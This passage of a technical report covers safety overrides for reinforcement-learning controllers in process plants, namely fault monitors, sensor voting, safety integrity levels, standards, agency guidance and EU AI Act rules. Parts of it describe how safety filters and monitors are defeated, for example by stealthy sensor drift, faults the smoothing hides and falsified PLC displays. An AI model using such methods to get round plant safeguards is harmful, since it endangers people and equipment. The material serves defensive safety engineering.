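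The agent that performs best under familiar disturbances can also be the worse choice when a plant's conditions change. *PC-Gym* (2024), a collection of simulated process plants, includes a test in which the temperature of a reactor's feed suddenly changes. When the feed went from 350 to 363 K, a disturbance used in training, an agent trained with the SAC algorithm reacted forcefully and coped better than a more cautious agent trained with the DDPG algorithm. Under a disturbance outside the training range, the SAC agent's forceful reaction caused a large temperature spike, and the DDPG agent did better.

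### A Simplex system that watches for physical faults

Ordinary Simplex relies on a fixed model of the plant, so a physical fault can invalidate its recoverable region. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, add a monitor that estimates how far the plant has departed from its model:

mismatch = smoothed value of (observed rate of change − rate of change predicted by the model)

As usual, the fallback takes over when the plant is about to leave the recoverable region. It also takes over if the mismatch is larger than normal modelling errors could cause. It uses an estimate of the mismatch to counteract the fault.

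Wang and colleagues prove that under this fallback, the faulty plant stays within a distance ε of the path that a fault-free plant would follow. The recoverable region must therefore shrink by ε on all sides. In the tank, an ε of 2 points would lower every ceiling by 2 points and reduce the reward by 2 percent, even in years without a fault. If ε is too large, the region disappears. A more responsive fallback reduces ε but can make the control loop less stable. Wang and colleagues also regain some of the lost region by preparing several fallbacks with different settings and using whichever one covers the current state.

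In 5,000 simulated aircraft runs with different starting states and fault times, the monitor detected the fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 percent of runs. In a separate test, it missed a fault whose effect oscillated so fast that the smoothing removed it. The plant would have continued towards the edge of the recoverable region before the fallback took over, and would have needed much longer to settle.

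The monitor does not detect software faults. When the main controller started issuing random commands, the aircraft responded as the model predicted, so the mismatch stayed normal. The boundary check caught this fault after 0.31 seconds.

The proof excludes sensor and actuator failures, which Wang and colleagues leave for future work. The level sensor that reads 3 points low would not trigger the monitor either, because a constant error does not affect the rate of change.

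### Falsified measurements

Attackers already target the equipment that an override might run on. In July 2026, US agencies updated a warning about a group linked to Iran that had disrupted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in American infrastructure. *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the attackers tried to load malicious files and alter the data on operators' screens. A malicious program could remove an override that runs on a PLC, and a false display could mislead the operators who are supposed to take over.

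An attacker can also leave the override in place and feed it false readings. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) cites research on deactivating safety filters by stealth. In the tank, an attacker could lower the level reading by an extra 0.01 points each minute, too little for a minute-by-minute check to detect. After about eight hours the reading would be 5 points low, and an agent that held the reading at 100 would fill the tank to the brim.

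In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) judge existing safe reinforcement learning methods ineffective against such attacks on drones, for example false satellite-navigation signals. Their controller uses a learned description of the drone's physical state instead of the raw measurements. During training, one network learns this description with the help of information that a real drone would not have, and a second network learns to reproduce it from the history of sensor readings alone. In their experiments, the controller kept drones safer than conventional methods did and coped better with attacks absent from its training. An override that used such an estimate would still need a limit on the estimate's error, which is difficult to prove for a neural network.

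*Secure Safety Filter* aims to guarantee safety for robots even under severe sensor attacks. In a process plant, a common way to keep a safety guarantee is to install several sensors and assume that at most one is wrong.

| Level sensors | Reading the override uses | One sensor reads too low | One sensor reads too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | the only one | the tank may overflow | lost production |
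| Two | the higher one | safe | lost production |
| Three | the middle one | safe | no loss |

Two sensors are enough to prevent an overflow, but an attacker who raises one reading can make the override restrict production. A third sensor removes that problem, which is why many safety instrumented systems act on two matching signals out of three. This arrangement fails if all three sensors share a fault, for example because the same technician calibrated them wrongly or because an attacker has reached the network that connects them.

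A shield can also check data against a physical law. In *BALLAST* (2026), an agent keeps changing an industrial network's configuration to confuse attackers, but does not control the process itself. A shield first tests each change on a digital twin of the plant and, if it rejects the change, keeps the old configuration for another interval. Since an attacker might feed false data to the twin, the shield also checks the mass balance, which requires inflow minus outflow to equal the change in the amount stored. It raises an alarm if the twin and the sensors agree but the mass balance fails, or if the twin and the sensors suddenly diverge while the mass balance still holds. In the tank, the first rule would expose a falsely frozen level reading, but not an attacker who altered the level and flow readings consistently.

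### A hazard missing from the specification

When the engineers calculated the tank's safe set, a low level was harmless, so they treated every state with an inflow of zero or less as safe. Suppose they later connect the outlet to a pump that runs dry if the level falls below 10. At level 12 with an inflow of −3, even the fastest correction lets the level fall to 10 and then 9, so this state is now unsafe. The old shield still allows it, and a fallback that drains the tank may lead to it.

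The sensors and the model are correct here, so monitoring will not reveal the problem and people have to find it. Process engineers do this in hazard reviews, where a team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen if a flow, level or temperature were higher or lower than intended. Installing an agent is a good reason to repeat the review, because the agent may run the plant in states that the old controller never produced.

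### Safety integrity levels

Hazard reviews are also the starting point for functional safety, which deals with protection that depends on equipment working correctly. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Engineers set a tolerable frequency for each accident, estimate its frequency without protection, and assign the required reduction to safety functions such as interlocks.

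Each safety function receives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets its reliability target. If the function has to act at most once a year, the standards limit the probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often, or keeps the plant safe continuously, they limit its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
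|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

Engineers can calculate these figures for hardware that fails at random. A programming error, however, produces the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. For software, the standards therefore prescribe methods of design, review and testing, which become stricter at each higher level.

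IEC 61511 also requires the safety instrumented system to be sufficiently separate from ordinary control. A sensor whose failure would upset the control loop should not also serve the interlock, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. An interlock that used the drifted level sensor and tripped above 100 would never act, because the reading stops at 100. A separate float switch at 100 would stop the inflow before the tank reached the brim, and the repeated trips would lead somebody to the faulty sensor.

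### What operating hours can show

A plant owner might hope to establish an agent's reliability from its record. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is

P(no failure) = e^(−λn)

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n per hour.

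| Time without a dangerous failure | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days (840 hours) | 0.0036 | 31 |
| 4 years (35,000 hours) | 0.00009 | 0.75 |
| 34 years (300,000 hours) | 0.00001 | 0.09 |

The first two periods match the ENEOS trial and the agent's later service, assuming that no dangerous failure occurred in either. Four years without a dangerous failure are still compatible with an average rate of one every 16 months. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires a rate below 0.00001 per hour in continuous operation, which would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate. SIL 2 would take 340 years. If one dangerous failure occurred during the demonstration, SIL 1 would take 54 years.

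Several identical plants could collect the hours faster if they run under similar conditions. The hours must also come from the same version of the agent. The agent that Luo and colleagues tested on chillers updated its policy every day, so each version ran for only 24 hours, which gives an upper bound of 0.125 failures per hour. If an agent keeps learning, the evidence has to come from an override that doesn't change.

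If the override rarely has to act, engineers can count demands instead of hours. After 29 demands without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in ten, the SIL 1 threshold for rare demands. The SIL 2 threshold, one in a hundred, takes 299 demands without a failure. A simulator can generate that many in an afternoon, but the result will be misleading if the simulator and the override use the same wrong model.

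### What the standards provide for machine learning

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 includes a table of software techniques that lists artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults during operation. The table makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2 to 4. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 has no specific rules for machine learning. The methods these standards prescribe also suit neural networks poorly. A reviewer can trace each line of an interlock's program to a written requirement, but can't do this for a network's millions of parameters.

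The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), addresses the subject most directly. It distinguishes three uses of AI, and the overrides in the research literature fall under more than one of them.

| Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | a neural network that decides which actions are safe |
| Controlling equipment that a conventional safety function protects | an agent behind an interlock or a calculated shield |
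| Designing a safety function | a safe set estimated by machine learning |

The British standards body BSI lists the ISO/IEC report as current. As a technical report, it describes methods and risks but contains no requirements, so a supplier cannot certify an agent against it.

Requirements are due to follow in ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a series of technical specifications. The series covers the same three uses, with details for machine learning and general advice on how security threats affect safety. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance on terms, methods and architectures. Part 3, which collects examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

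### Whether a shield counts as a protection layer

Engineers call each independent safeguard against an accident a protection layer. If a shield counts as one, the interlock behind it can have a lower safety integrity level and cost less. Whether a shield counts depends mostly on where it runs.

| Where the shield runs | How engineers can count it under IEC 61511 |
|---|---|
| On the agent's controller, with the agent's sensors | as part of the control system |
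| On a separate controller in the ordinary control system, with its own sensors | as one protection layer that reduces risk by a factor of at most 10 |
| In the safety instrumented system | as a safety function with its own integrity level, if it meets the full standard |

Most shields in the research literature belong in the top row, because they read the same measurements as the agent.

The shield can still help there by reducing how often the interlock has to act. Suppose the tank may overflow at most once in 5,000 years, and every dangerous control failure would cause an overflow unless the interlock acted. Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 per hour, or roughly one failure in ten years. After four trouble-free years, the upper bound on an agent's failure rate is 0.75 failures a year.

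| Control | Demands on the interlock per year | Permitted probability of interlock failure | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.1 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| Agent with a four-year record | 0.75 | 0.00027 | SIL 3 |
| The same agent with a shield that counts as a layer | 0.075 | 0.0027 | SIL 2 |

Replacing the conventional controller with the agent raises the required level from 2 to 3, and the shield brings it back to 2. A shield that isn't credited as a protection layer might prevent just as many failures, but the owner would need other evidence of this before choosing a weaker interlock.

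The evidence required for a shield also depends on how often the agent needs it. In the reactor study by Bo and colleagues, an unsupervised agent left the safe set in 7.9 percent of 20-minute test runs, or about one demand every four hours. A shield needed that often has to meet the hourly limits, so the 29 successful demands would not be enough. Training that makes interventions rare therefore makes it easier to show that the shield is adequate.

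The choice also depends on how complex the shield is. The tank's shield consists of a few ceilings, which an engineer could program into a safety controller and check by hand. A predictive filter that solves a new optimisation every minute would be much harder to verify to the same standard. A practical arrangement keeps the complicated filter in the control system, where it protects performance and prevents needless trips, and puts a simpler, stricter limit in the safety system.

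### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US agency that led the list of publishers, is voluntary. It recommends that plant owners:

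- ask first whether established technology would meet the need
- test the AI system away from production, later with real hardware attached
- limit its active control of equipment when no human is in the loop
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control
- add the ways in which the AI system can fail, and how to bypass it, to the plant's safety procedures
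- keep operators practised in running the plant without it

The agencies also warn that AI systems may miss strict timing requirements, lose accuracy as processes change, and fail to meet safety certification requirements for critical infrastructure. They consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions.

The advice about human oversight is hard to apply to a fast agent. Approving an action every five minutes would mean 288 approvals a day, most of them routine. In practice, operators supervise such agents and can stop them. The guidance allows this, since it recommends limiting unsupervised control but does not rule it out. However, it also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice, which is a reason to have an automatic fallback.

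In October 2026, the US National Security Agency issued advice for operational technology in national security and defence. According to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, owners should assume that an attacker may already be inside the network and continually verify users, devices and communications. These checks make it harder to forge the sensor messages that an override relies on, but they do not help when a genuine sensor has drifted.

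### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that serve as safety components. Lawmakers narrowed the term "safety component" in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for performance optimisation, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

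An agent that only saves energy in an office building will therefore usually fall outside the definition, but a neural network that decides which of the agent's actions are safe falls within it, because safety is the network's purpose. An agent that optimises a hazardous process behind an interlock is harder to classify, because its failure could be dangerous but the interlock should prevent the harm. The amended articles do not specify whether to judge the failure with or without the interlock.

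An AI system that serves as a safety component is high-risk only if it also belongs to a regulated product that requires an outside assessment, or to listed infrastructure. The list covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Union's *Recital 55* describes the safety components of this infrastructure as systems that directly protect it or people's health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The Commission's draft guidelines require all the conditions to be met, and *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls them a narrow gateway. A village microgrid could meet them. Chemical production is not on the infrastructure list, so a butadiene column would not qualify that way, though its equipment might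 come under product law.

| Type of system | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Safety components of listed infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery, through new rules under the machinery regulation | by 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly. For an agent that keeps learning, owners and regulators will have to decide when retraining counts as such a change.
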